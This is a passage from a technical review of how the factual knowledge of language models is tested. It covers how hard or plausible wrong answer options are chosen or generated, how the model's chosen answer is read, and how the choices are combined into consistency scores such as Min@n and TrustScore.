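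The data came from 4 January 2021, sixteen days before Biden took office. Biden was a valid distractor then, but he would have been the correct answer for a model trained a year later. Examiners therefore need to match the date of the knowledge base to that of the training text.

### How hard the distractors were

The main experiment tested Pythia-6.9B, an open model from 2023, on 1,000 Wikidata facts, some about well-known entities and some about obscure ones. Ammar Khodja and colleagues used a template to write one cloze sentence for each fact, then computed Min@n for up to 100 distractors per fact. A lower score means harder distractors.

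Temp+Sem distractors were clearly harder than random ones, and ApprOpt distractors were the hardest, especially when there were few of them. The first ApprOpt distractor alone had higher plausibility than the correct answer for about 60% of the facts. Min@n levelled off near 0.35 as the number of distractors grew.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues interpret this plateau as a group of facts that withstand ApprOpt distractors. The plateau also follows from the definition of Min@n. If the search always found the most plausible wrong entity first, a correct answer that beat it would beat all the others too, and Min@n would be the same for every $n$. The fall from about 0.40 to 0.35 must therefore come from strong distractors that the narrower searches missed. The plateau is roughly the share of facts for which the correct answer is the model's most probable entity of the right type.

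This quantity is also called the in-type rank, the position of the correct answer among all entities of its type. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) used it to find out why models do better when the prompt contains a few example facts. Adding the examples improved the rank for 33% of the questions, left it unchanged for 35% and worsened it for 31%. The examples showed the model what type of answer to give but hardly helped it find the right one.

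Gekhman and colleagues also took wrong answers from the model's own sampled answers, because a random sample of the world's 8.2 billion people would contain almost nobody whom a model might mistake for a particular person's spouse. One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Using a randomly chosen carmaker as the wrong answer would probably not have exposed this confusion.

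Larger models did only slightly better against ApprOpt distractors. Ammar Khodja and colleagues extrapolated from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, that a model would need about $2\times10^{19}$ parameters to reach an Avg@20 of 0.9. All five models had trained on the same amount of text, so the projection reflects only the effect of size. It is a poor guide to current models, which are trained on far more text.

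### Formerly true answers

Temp+Sem and Sem gave identical curves in the main experiment because only about 1% of Wikidata facts list a formerly true answer. Ammar Khodja and colleagues therefore drew another 1,000 facts that each had at least one former answer. On these, putting the former answers first lowered Min@1 by 0.17 compared with Sem. So former answers are among the best distractors for relations such as offices and team memberships, but few other questions have any.

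A model that has stored the current answer can still score a former answer higher. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 changes of office-holder from Wikidata, including heads of government, chief executives and sports coaches. They compared the scores that four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, gave to the old and new names. Each model scored the old name higher in 53% to 54% of the records.

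Many of these failures may occur simply because the model hasn't stored the new name. Hossain and colleagues therefore looked for records in which the model gave the new name a high enough score when the question included a date, but favoured the old name when it didn't. These conflicts made up 4% to 10% of the records that passed their check for stored knowledge. Putting a date in front of the question was enough to recover the new name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. A former answer therefore tests both whether the model has stored the current fact and whether it treats that fact as the default.

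The date the training text ends also matters. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates office-holders who had left by that date from those who were still in office then and left later. If a model names Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when the governor was Josh Shapiro, its answer may still match its training text. An examiner who wants to test stored facts should use only people who left office before the training text ended.

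In later work with several of the same colleagues, Ammar Khodja kept the answer fixed and varied the date. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) introduces TimeStress, a set of 2,003 facts that were true for a limited period. For example, the question of who was president of the USA, with the answer Barack Obama, begins with either "In 2011" (correct) or "In 1998" (incorrect). A model passes a comparison if it gives the answer a higher probability after the correct date than after the incorrect one. On average, each fact has 11 correct dates and 74 incorrect ones.

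The five best of 18 models won 72% to 83% of these comparisons, a score that corresponds to Avg@n. But the best model won every comparison for only 11% of the facts, which corresponds to Min@n. The 11% comes from the published version by Ammar Khodja and colleagues; their preprint gave 6%. Min@n can be much lower than Avg@n because a model that places a fact in roughly the right period will still make a few mistakes among hundreds of comparisons.

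### Agreement with human judgement

Harder distractors are useful only if they make the score a better measure of knowledge. To check this, Ammar Khodja and colleagues used human assessments of GPT2-XL, a 2019 model, on 210 facts. One group had prompted the model about each fact until it named something of the right type, and another had marked the answers as correct or incorrect. The markers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.4, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is full agreement.

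Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared each automatic measure with the human scores using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of facts that the two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.28 means the rankings agree on 64% of pairs. They repeated the calculation on three parts of the data, which gives a rough idea of how much the result varies.

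| Measure | Mean tau | Standard deviation | Tau on each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random distractors | 0.225 | 0.021 | 0.24, 0.20, 0.23 |
| Temp+Sem distractors | 0.242 | 0.023 | 0.22, 0.27, 0.24 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.262 | 0.047 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.23 |
| ApprOpt distractors | 0.282 | 0.024 | 0.31, 0.26, 0.27 |
| Language model as judge | 0.293 | 0.029 | 0.27, 0.28, 0.33 |

ApprOpt did better than random distractors on all three parts, but its other leads are less certain. It beat plain probability by 0.02 on average, less than half of plain probability's standard deviation, and did worse than it on the first part. It also did worse than Temp+Sem on the second part. The language model judge, GPT-3.5, beat ApprOpt by only 0.011. With about 70 facts in each part and one old model, the data support the claim that ApprOpt is better than random distractors but can't rank the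 top three measures.

ApprOpt has a clearer advantage in needing fewer distractors. It came close to its best agreement with about 15, whereas Temp+Sem needed about 110 and random selection about 130. A large enough random sample will contain a few strong competitors, but ApprOpt searches for them directly. However, each search requires running the model, while Sem can retrieve distractors without running it.

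Comparing answers also makes the score less sensitive to badly worded sentences. A template such as "[subject] is located in the [object]" works for the United States but produces "the Japan". Of 77 sentences made from templates, 45.5% had at least one minor fault, often a missing or extra article. Ammar Khodja and colleagues scored 32 faulty sentences and their corrected versions, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. The agreement (tau) was 0.92 for ApprOpt, 0.63 for plain probability and 0.58 for the language model judge.

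This is probably because a superfluous "the" lowers the probabilities of Japan, China and France together, so their order barely changes. But the coarseness of Min@n may explain part of the gap. With one sentence per fact, Min@n can only be 0 or 1, so a tau of 0.92 would mean that about one of the 32 facts changed its score. Plain probability changes a little with every correction, and each change can alter the ranking.

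### Can different models take the same test?

ApprOpt produces a separate list of distractors for each model. Sem and Temp+Sem use the same distractors for all models, which Ammar Khodja and colleagues consider an advantage because it makes the models' scores comparable.

Giving every model the distractor list made for one of them would be unfair. Phang, Chen and colleagues studied a similar problem with 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), using one model at a time to remove the easy questions from existing tests. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering with the strongest model none scored above 45%. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and models did especially badly when they shared a base model with the filter. Filtering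 also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed. Strong distractors carry a similar risk, because a "wrong" answer to which a model assigns high probability may be correct but missing from Wikidata.

Giving each model its own list of distractors is fairer than it looks. If the search were exact, every model would in effect be tested against all the wrong entities of the right type, and its list would contain only the ones that could change the result. Suppose the correct answer ranks third among all entities of its type. Two of the model's 20 strongest distractors then rank above it, so Avg@20 is 0.9 and Min@20 is 0, whichever two they are. The scores stop being comparable when the beam search misses strong distractors for one model more often than for another. ApprOpt also needs next-token probabilities, so an examiner can't use it on a model that is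 available only through a chat window.

Fixed lists avoid these problems but are often easier. *Multilingual LAMA* (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021) used all the objects that occur with a relation in its data as candidates. The multilingual model tended to complete "X was born in" with a year, and restricting the candidates to cities prevented this. For answers of more than one token, the share of correct first choices rose from 3% to 17%, averaged over 53 languages. This gain came from excluding continuations of the wrong type or grammatical form, not from any added knowledge in the model.

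Luo and colleagues used three random wrong entities per question. When ChatGPT answered questions about facts such as birthplaces and dates of birth, it was right 51% of the time with these options and 20% without them. Since a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, much of the difference could come from guessing and elimination.

Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) compared 22 models on *BEAR*, a more careful fixed test of 7,731 facts. They kept only facts with a single correct answer and dropped relations that change often, such as a person's place of residence. They also made each answer correct equally often within a relation. In the older LAMA data, "Antarctica" was the answer to 72% of the questions about continents, so a model could do well by always choosing it. But *BEAR* still takes its options from the whole relation. In its example about the capital of Uganda, the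 options are Kampala, Thimphu, Buenos Aires and Bandar Seri Begawan, and a model that merely associates Kampala with Africa can reject the other three.

Statistical methods could in principle make scores comparable across tests with different questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses item response theory, which estimates a model's ability from its answers while accounting for how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. But estimating those two properties requires answers from many models to the same question, which are missing for a distractor that ApprOpt finds for only one model.

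### Close distractors in work from 2026

The choice of distractors can reverse a finding. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* tested whether a model could answer in Persian about facts it had learned in English. The researchers first removed every Persian training sentence that mentioned the subjects of those facts. Each question had four distractors, either random objects from the same relation or close alternatives. For a capital, the close alternatives included the country's largest other city and the capitals of its neighbours.

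In English, the model answered 67.4% of the questions correctly with random distractors and 51.6% with close ones. The researchers then checked its Persian answers on the facts it had answered correctly in English. With random distractors, it was right on 55.2% of the facts about Persian subjects and 48.7% of the others, so knowledge of Persian subjects seemed to carry over better. With close distractors, which kept the model from picking an Iranian city just because the subject's name was Persian, the figures were 25.0% and 41.5%.

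In some formats, choosing a wrong entity that is closer to the right one doesn't make a false statement harder to reject. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SWORD*, replaced the subject or object of 500 Wikidata triples and asked five models whether the resulting sentences were true. Some substitutes were random entities, and others were closer to the original in Wikidata's network of facts. Across eight languages, the models were as accurate or more accurate on the closer substitutes in 59 of 80 comparisons. Park and colleagues suspect that the nonsensical sentences random substitutes can produce are so unlike the training text that models respond to them erratically.

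These results are compatible with those for Pythia. Park and colleagues' random substitutes could be of any type, whereas Ammar Khodja and colleagues always required a shared type. The models in *SWORD* also judged one sentence at a time. A nonsensical option is easy to reject when the correct answer is beside it, but a model that has to judge a single sentence true or false has nothing to compare it with. The pattern also varied by model. Closer substitutes were at least as easy in all 16 comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Mistral Nemo showed no clear tendency.

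*HiddenPathQA* (2026) selects distractors from Wikidata using two of the criteria together. Each distractor must have the same type as the answer and lie within three links of the question's entities, which excludes unrelated people like Hugo Heermann. Only the correct answer also fits the chain of relations in the question. The researchers checked by hand that the distractors in the final 1,055 questions were plausible but clearly wrong. For larger tests, Ammar Khodja and colleagues released Orange's *DistFactAssessLM*, code that lets users compare the automatic strategies on their own facts.

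All these methods start from a known correct answer, but an examiner could also start the ApprOpt search from a model's response. If the model falsely answered that King David built the first temple, the search would very likely return Solomon. Scoring the two names by plausibility would add little, because a model that always picks the most probable token has usually already given its most plausible answer, in this case David. The examiner would learn more by listing both names and asking the model to choose.

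## Can language models write the distractors themselves?

Language models can write plausible distractors for almost any answer, but they are less reliable at ensuring that the distractors are wrong. They can handle more kinds of answers than substitution rules, which need a suitable word or name to replace. One reading passage attributes Nikola Tesla's abilities to "his mother's genetics and influence". No knowledge base is likely to have an entry for that phrase, and changing "mother" to "father" produces only one alternative. A language model given the passage without this answer generated "his Serb religious upbringing" and "the family's wealth".

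Rules also have trouble with numbers. A rule that adds two to a number does so whether the number is a year or a count of someone's children. A language model can use the question to find a believable range.

Other answers don't appear in any knowledge base. In *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) wrote 3,000 questions about future events and about people with randomly assembled names, to test whether models make claims about things they cannot know. If a model names the mother of an invented person, DBpedia probably has no entry for her, but another language model can still suggest other names as distractors.

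### Asking another model for alternatives

Zheng, Lapata and Pan, who had all worked on TrustScore, kept its basic idea in the new study but replaced its substitution rules with a prompt. They gave each question and the tested model's response to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, and asked for 20 distractors "similar yet distinct" from the response. Their program then built 20 multiple-choice questions, each with the response, three random distractors from the list and an "unsure" option.

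One of the two worked examples in the prompt asks who was president of the United States in 2010. The answer is Barack Obama, and the distractors are 20 other presidents, from George W. Bush back to Grover Cleveland. All are wrong and of the right type, but some are harder to reject than others. To reject Bush, Bill Clinton and Donald Trump, a model must have stored roughly when each held office. Cleveland, William McKinley and William Howard Taft are much easier to reject, since all three had died by 1930.

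The other example asks for the name of the first cloned sheep. The expected answer is Dolly, and the distractors include Polly, Molly, Holly, Daisy, Tilly and Jolly. The prompt asks for 20 distractors, but the list has only 18. Most are names that sound like "Dolly" or would suit a pet, so a model can reject them if it has any association between Dolly and cloning. Polly and Molly are better distractors, because the institute that cloned Dolly gave these names to two sheep it cloned a year later. The list omits Megan and Morag, which the same institute had cloned from embryo cells the year before Dolly. They would be the hardest names to reject, but they are also arguably correct, because Dolly was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, not the first cloned sheep.

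The sheep example is also capitalized inconsistently. The response has "dolly" in lower case, while every distractor has a capital letter. If GPT-3.5 copies this pattern, the response will stand out from the other options.

Both examples start from an answer that the prompt treats as correct, but in the actual test the response may be false. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney. GPT-3.5 would very probably include Canberra in its list, whereas TrustScore's entity lookup would find it only by chance. Including Canberra improves the test, because the model then has to choose between its error and the correct answer. But Canberra would be one of 20 names, and each question uses three, so it would appear in about three of the 20 questions. A model that chose Canberra whenever it appeared would still choose Sydney in the other 17.

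### Filling a gap and filtering the results

Çavuşoğlu, Şen and Sert (2024), in *DisGeM*, use an older kind of language model, which predicts missing words from the text on both sides of a gap. Their system produced the Tesla options. It needs no extra training and works in four steps:

1. It removes the answer from the passage and leaves a gap for each missing token. It also tries slightly longer and shorter gaps to vary the length of the distractors.
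2. It fills the gap one token at a time, so that each choice fits the tokens already there. In the best-rated version, it alternates between the left and right ends of the gap.
3. It ranks the candidates by the probabilities of their tokens.
4. It removes candidates that mean the same as the answer, then removes candidates that mean the same as each other.

The ranking has to allow for length, because multiplying more probabilities gives a smaller product. Çavuşoğlu and colleagues therefore take the geometric mean of a candidate's $r$ token probabilities:

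$$T_{\text{rank}}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{r}p_i\right)^{1/r}.$$

Suppose one candidate has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and another has three with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The products are 0.10 and 0.08, which would favour the shorter candidate. The geometric means are about 0.32 and 0.43, so the longer one ranks higher.

In the last step, the system uses an entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. It removes a candidate only if the original text and a version containing the candidate each follow from the other. This catches paraphrases but can miss correct answers that are broader or narrower than the original answer. If Tesla credited his mother's genetics and influence, then he credited his mother, but the reverse doesn't follow. The filter could keep "his mother" as a distractor, although it correctly answers the question "Who did Tesla credit for his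 abilities?"

A candidate can also be too obviously wrong. One of the system's suggestions was "his mother's education", but the passage mentions that she never had any formal education.

Çavuşoğlu and colleagues gave 30 people an English test with gaps in three passages. The participants chose the right word 63.6% of the time with DisGeM's distractors, 76.3% with distractors written by teachers and 81.0% with those of an earlier system. The researchers take the lower score as a sign that their distractors are more effective. But accuracy alone can't show this, because people would also score lower if some distractors fitted the gap as well as the official answer.

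The system works only if the answer is a stretch of text it can remove. A closed-book question has no passage, but an examiner could remove the answer from the model's own full-sentence response. The entailment model would then compare the candidates with that response. If the response was false, the filter would remove other wordings of the same error and leave the correct answer among the candidates.

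### Training a generator on exam questions

*D-GEN* (Byun and Choi, 2025) trained two versions of Meta's Llama model to write distractors, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from existing exams and reading tests. Each model learned to produce the wrong options when given a question and its correct answer. A program then checks that there are three different distractors and that none repeats the correct answer. If the check fails, the model tries again.

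To evaluate the larger version, Byun and Choi replaced the distractors in MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects. They tested 21 models on both versions of the exam, once with no sample questions in the prompt and once with five, which gave 42 sets of results. The rankings on the two exams were almost identical. Spearman's correlation, which compares positions in two rankings, was 0.99 out of a possible 1. Kendall's tau was 0.94, which means that about 97% of the pairs of results were in the same order on both exams.

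Such agreement is easier to reach when the models' scores differ widely, and here they ranged from about 25%, no better than guessing, to about 80%. Closely matched models could switch ranks. With five sample questions, Gemma-2-27B led Qwen2.5-7B by 0.9 points on the original exam but trailed it by 2.3 points on the new one.

A stable ranking also doesn't show that the new distractors are wrong answers. Suppose one question in ten now had a second correct option, and models that knew the answer chose this option half the time. A model that used to score 80% would lose four points and one that scored 50% would lose 2.5, so their order would stay the same. The actual scores fell by about five points on average and by up to nine, which could be because the distractors were harder or because some were correct. This difference matters more for a consistency test than for a ranking, because the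 examiner draws a conclusion about each response.

Byun and Choi's other test measures how a model divides its confidence among the four options. If the probabilities are $p_A$ to $p_D$, their entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{i\in\{A,B,C,D\}}p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

The entropy is 0 if the model puts all its confidence in one option and 2 if it divides it equally among the four options. It is about 0.24 with 0.97 on one option and 0.01 on each of the others, and about 1.36 with 0.7 on one and 0.1 on each of the others. If the generated distractors draw as much of a model's confidence as the human ones do, the entropy should be similar on the two exams.

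Byun and Choi compared three models in four subject areas. Only one of the twelve comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, with Llama's entropy in the social sciences rising from 0.812 to 0.836. But average entropy rose in eleven of the twelve, which suggests a small overall increase and is consistent with the lower scores on the new exam.

Like the ranking, entropy doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. A model has an entropy of 1 whether it divides its confidence equally between the right answer and a tempting wrong one or between two correct answers. Entropy also doesn't depend on which option the model prefers, so a confident error counts the same as an equally confident correct answer.

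Human ratings fill part of this gap. Judges scored distractors for seven other kinds of task from 1 to 5 on qualities including how clearly wrong they were. Maths distractors scored 5.00 for being clearly wrong, but commonsense distractors scored only 3.76. In one commonsense question, the task is to identify a plausible effect of a student forgetting to do her assignment. The official answer is "She made up an excuse", but the distractors include "She did not turn in her homework" and "She got in trouble", which are both at least as plausible.

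Training did more to make the distractors misleading than to make them clearly wrong. On the commonsense questions, the score for how likely the distractors were to mislead rose from 3.25 with an untrained Llama to 4.06 with the trained model, while the score for wrongness rose only from 3.63 to 3.76. On summaries and translations, training made the distractors slightly less clearly wrong.

### Using the tested model's own alternatives

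The tested model can also write the distractors. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) use this method in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* to correct models that express too much confidence. In their example, a model that knows nothing about the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan might put 60% confidence in the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% in the claim that he was born in 1990. The two claims can't both be true, so the total of 120% shows that the model tends to accept whatever claim the prompt contains.

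Their method, DINCo, first has the model answer the question. It then collects other probable answers with a beam search, much like ApprOpt but without a knowledge base to restrict the search. If the examiner has no access to token probabilities, the model lists alternatives in response to a prompt. The model rates each answer in a separate prompt, and the method divides the rating of the original answer by the total:

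$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0)=\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\ f(c_0)+\sum_{c}f(c)\,w_{\text{unique}}(c)\,w_{\text{contra}}(c)\right)}.$$

$f$ is the model's rating, $c_0$ is the original answer, and the sum is over the distractors $c$. The two weights come from an entailment model. The first is lower for distractors that repeat each other, and the second for those that don't contradict the original answer.

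Suppose the original answer is "1980", the distractors are "1990", "the year 1990" and "the 1980s", and all four have a rating of 0.6. The two versions of 1990 get a weight of one half each, and "the 1980s" gets a weight of zero because it is compatible with 1980. The total is then 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.2, and the corrected confidence is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. Without the weights, the total would be 2.4 and the confidence 0.25.

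The weights made a large difference. Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. On trivia questions, the open model Qwen3-8B had an error of 0.171 with the weights and 0.358 without them. The unweighted version was worse than the model's original ratings, which had an error of 0.240.

The full method averages the corrected rating with the share of repeated samples that agree with the answer.

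| Model and questions | Original rating | Corrected rating | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trivia | 0.387 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
| GPT-4.1, harder factual questions | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.089 |

The correction reduced the error for all three models. Adding the repeated samples helped two of them but made the smallest one worse.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin have the model judge each option separately, because a model that sees them together can make its percentages add up to 100 by simple arithmetic. This hides that it would have accepted each answer alone. The multiple-choice consistency tests have the same weakness. If a model would accept 1980 and 1990 when shown each alone, but chooses 1980 whenever the two appear together, the test counts 1980 as a stable answer.

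The tested model's own alternative answers can be strong distractors. Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B rate ten of its own candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. Its most likely answer was also its highest-rated one for only 592 of the questions.

The Volvo B58 question from Gekhman and colleagues shows how such competitors affect a measurement. Two of its six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were correct and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the candidates by how likely the model was to produce them ordered three of the eight pairs correctly. Asking the model whether each answer was true ordered five correctly, and the classifier that used the model's internal activity ordered all eight correctly. If the only candidates had been "Volvo" and "BMW engines", without the more tempting "BMW", all the methods would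 have given much the same result.

Across all the questions, the classifier scored on average 40% higher than the best method based on output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Gekhman and colleagues needed the correct answers to calculate these scores, because a second language model compared each sample with the known answer to label it correct or incorrect.

The alternatives a model generates may not include the correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that all 1,000 samples were wrong on 56% of the questions, so they had to add the correct answer by hand. On those questions, a consistency test built only from the samples would have compared wrong answers with each other.

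### How models reason when they write wrong options

Newer models can write out their reasoning before answering, which lets researchers study how they arrive at a distractor. For *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026) gave 429 school maths questions to DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 and analysed a sample of 240 pieces of written reasoning. DeepSeek worked out a full solution before proposing any distractors in 92.5% of cases, and GLM in 97.8%. In about three-quarters of these, the model then introduced an error at a particular step, such as forgetting to invert a fraction before multiplying. About 3% of the distractors came from superficial changes to the correct answer.

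DeepSeek wrote better distractors when it reasoned first. Its distractors then included 52% of the teachers', compared with 34% when it answered directly, and the average number of accidentally correct options among the three for each question fell from 0.39 to 0.02. Matching the teachers' choices is a strict standard, since other wrong answers can be just as good. Given a description of a student error, DeepSeek produced answers consistent with that error 92% of the time, but only 62% of its answers matched a distractor the teachers had written for it.

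The remaining failures came mainly from two sources. The model sometimes didn't find the correct solution, and giving it the solution raised its match with the teachers from 52% to 56%. The model was also too selective, and in 30 of its weaker results it considered and then dropped about one good distractor per question.

These findings may not apply to stored facts, such as who built the first temple, because recalling a fact doesn't involve the steps at which a student can go wrong in a maths problem. But Zengaffinen and colleagues' results do suggest a problem for tests without an answer key. Suppose the tested model answers David and the generator works out that the correct answer is Solomon. A generator prompted for wrong answers will then probably leave Solomon out, although he is the most useful alternative. An examiner who wants to challenge a possibly false response should therefore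 ask the generator for other plausible answers, whether right or wrong.

### Automatic checks and shared weaknesses

Because a generator can produce thousands of distractors, researchers often have another language model check them. In *SciCustom*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) build science tests from existing questions and answers, and use a language model to write the wrong options. They had Claude Opus 4.6 rate 500 of the questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The averages were 8.7 for the absence of superficial clues and 7.9 for scientific plausibility.

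They also tested for clues more directly by giving Claude the options with a simplified question and no scientific context. It chose the right answer 22% of the time, close to random guessing. This is stronger evidence than the ratings because it measures whether a model can use a clue, not just whether it reports one. The test doesn't show that the distractors are wrong, so three chemistry students checked 50 questions and judged 92% of them scientifically accurate.

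The source of the questions seems to matter more than who writes the wrong options. Gu and colleagues ranked ten models on their tests and compared the results with rankings from tests compiled by experts. Across eleven subjects, the correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.89, but when GPT-5 wrote entire tests without existing data, they ranged from −0.11 to 0.52.

Language models can misunderstand the task of judging distractors. Byun and Choi told GPT-4o to give higher scores to wrong options. It gave low scores to 123 of 700 examples, and in 32 of these it had marked the distractors down for being wrong. They used human judges instead.

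A judge may also share weaknesses with the models under test. Gu and colleagues compared ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of their judge. If both are weak in the same area of chemistry, the judge may approve a correct answer as a distractor.

The same risk applies to generators. Zheng, Lapata and Pan tested 26 models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, which received distractors from a related model. If neither model has stored anything about an obscure author, the generator can produce only generic names, and the tested model may keep its response because the list contains no strong alternative. A shared origin can also make a test harder, as Phang and colleagues found when they filtered questions with a model related to the one being tested. In Byun and Choi's experiment, the only significant rise in entropy occurred in Llama-3.3-70B, the model from which they had built the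 generator. But with twelve comparisons, one such result could easily be chance.

When one model writes the response and another writes the distractors, differences in style can also give the response away. D-GEN's distractors tend to copy the correct answer's capitalization and punctuation, which makes the options harder to tell apart by appearance. Taking all the options from the tested model should also keep their style similar, but they may then all reflect the same mistake. An examiner could reduce both problems by collecting distractors from several unrelated models and rewriting all the options, including the response, in one format.

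## How are the model's choices turned into a consistency score?

Once the options are ready, the examiner determines which one the model chose, repeats the test with other distractors, and combines the results into a score. Misreading a choice can make a stable answer look unstable.

### Reading the letter

Zheng, Lapata and Pan label the options A to E and instruct the model to output only the letter of its answer. Their prompt also includes five sample questions, whose correct letters are E, C, B, D and A, so that the model can copy the format. These samples matter for LLaMA, one of the three models they use, because it had no training in following instructions.

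An examiner with access to token probabilities can compare the probabilities of the five letters directly after "Answer:". Otherwise, the examiner can let the model write a response, then extract the choice with a program that searches for patterns such as "The answer is C" or with another language model. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared these methods on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Human readers recorded the intended option in 1,000 outputs, and the researchers used kappa to measure each method's agreement with them.

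| Prompt | Letter probability | Pattern search | Extractor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No format specified | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Reason first, then answer | – | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Fixed answer format | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Five sample questions | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

In one of their examples, the reply begins "A desert environment is characterized by low rainfall" and ends by favouring option C. The letter probability gives A, perhaps because the reply starts with the word "A". The pattern search finds nothing, but the extractor and the human reader both record C.

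A fixed format avoids most of these errors, but it prevents the model from reasoning first. On science and maths questions, the models' accuracy was 47.2% when they reasoned first and 43.6% with a fixed format. On humanities questions, which depend more on recall, it was 55.0% either way. An examiner who tests stored facts can therefore probably require a fixed format without lowering accuracy much.

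Missed choices matter most for a test that ends at the first failure. The pattern search found no answer in 8.2% of outputs when the models reasoned first, compared with 0.6% for the fixed format. If a model always chose its own response, but the program missed 8.2% of the choices at random and counted each miss as a switch, the response would fail a ten-question test 58% of the time. With a miss rate of 0.6%, it would fail 6% of the time.

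Extractor models can also assign an answer to a text that doesn't clearly give one. When Molfese and colleagues gave one of them 1,000 outputs whose reasoning supported one option but whose last line named another, it marked only 1.9% as having no valid answer. In one version of a second test, where the texts didn't commit to any option, it still assigned a letter to 67.6% of them, and 82.3% of those letters were correct. The extractor had apparently answered the question itself. In a consistency test, such an extractor would make true responses look more stable than false ones.

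### Reading the probability of each option's text

The examiner can also ignore the letters and compute the probability the model assigns to each option's text as a continuation of the question. This works for models that can't follow instructions, but it requires token probabilities, and the result depends on how each option is worded.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem using GPT-2 and GPT-3. In one example, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which means nearly the same and is not an option. In another example, GPT-3 rates "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but rates "Canada" above "U.S.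 of A."

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the probability of the same text after a neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:":

$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{P(y\mid\text{question})}{P(y\mid\text{neutral prompt})}.$$

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the neutral prompt, while "puddle" has 0.002 and 0.0004. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but dividing each answer's first probability by its second gives corrected scores of 100 for "whirlpool bath" and 5 for "puddle". With the largest GPT-3 model, this correction raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%. On another set, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%.

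In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) tested how wording affects the scores of models that should have the same knowledge. They trained pairs of models, one on English text and the other on a Spanish translation of it. When the smallest pair wrote free answers to school science questions, the two models scored almost the same, 33.1% and 33.2%. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities each model gave to the answer options, the English model scored 71.6% and the Spanish model 66.3%. Dividing each option's probability by its probability without the question still left a gap of 4.4 points.

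Their method, ParaEval, has another language model write up to five paraphrases of every option, then scores each option by its most probable wording:

$$s_i=\max_j \log P(a_i^{(j)}\mid q).$$

Here $q$ is the question and $a_i^{(j)}$ is the $j$th wording of option $i$. Janeiro and colleagues use the maximum because they want to test whether the model recognises the fact in at least one wording, whereas an average would test whether it recognises the fact in all of them. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, this scoring method reduced the gap between the largest pair of models from 3.4 points to 0.4.

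When an answer has several names, taking the maximum can give a different result from summing over the labels, as Ammar Khodja and colleagues do. In the invented example about Kazakhstan's capital, the sum favoured Astana, but the maximum would favour Almaty by 0.35 to 0.30. The sum seems better here, because the model's support for Astana is split between two official names.

The examiner has to paraphrase all the options. When Janeiro and colleagues replaced only the correct answer with its most probable wording, the smallest English model's accuracy rose by about 8 points. When they replaced only the distractors this way, accuracy fell by about 12 points. A consistency test that compares text probabilities has the same imbalance, because the response is in the tested model's own words and the distractors are not. Such a test would therefore tend to overstate consistency. Showing the model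 the options and asking for a letter at least makes it process the alternatives before it chooses.

### One failure or an average

Let $R_i$ be the model's choice in question $i$, let $r$ be its original response, and let $[R_i=r]$ be 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. TrustScore's strict rule then amounts to

$$\text{Trust}_{BC}(q,r)=\prod_{i=1}^{10}[R_i=r].$$

The score is 1 only if the model chooses its response all ten times.

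Zheng, Lapata and Pan replaced the strict rule with an average over 20 questions, in which "unsure" takes the place of "None of the above":

$$\text{Cons}(q,r)=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}[R_i=r].$$

The two rules differ in the same way as Min@n and Avg@n do. A response that the model keeps 19 times out of 20 has a Cons of 0.95, but it scores 0 under the strict rule if the one switch occurs during the test.

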